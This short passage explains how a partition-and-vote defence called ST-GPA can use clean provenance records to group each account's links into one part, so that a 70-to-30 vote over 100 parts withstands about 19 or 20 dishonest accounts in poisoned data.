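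A vote can use provenance without excluding anyone. The proof behind ST-GPA allows the hash function to use any information known to be clean. If the record of which account created each link is clean, the defender can put all of an account's links in the same part. With 100 parts and a vote of 70 to 30, the prediction would then survive 19 or 20 dishonest accounts, however many links each of them added. This protection depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.
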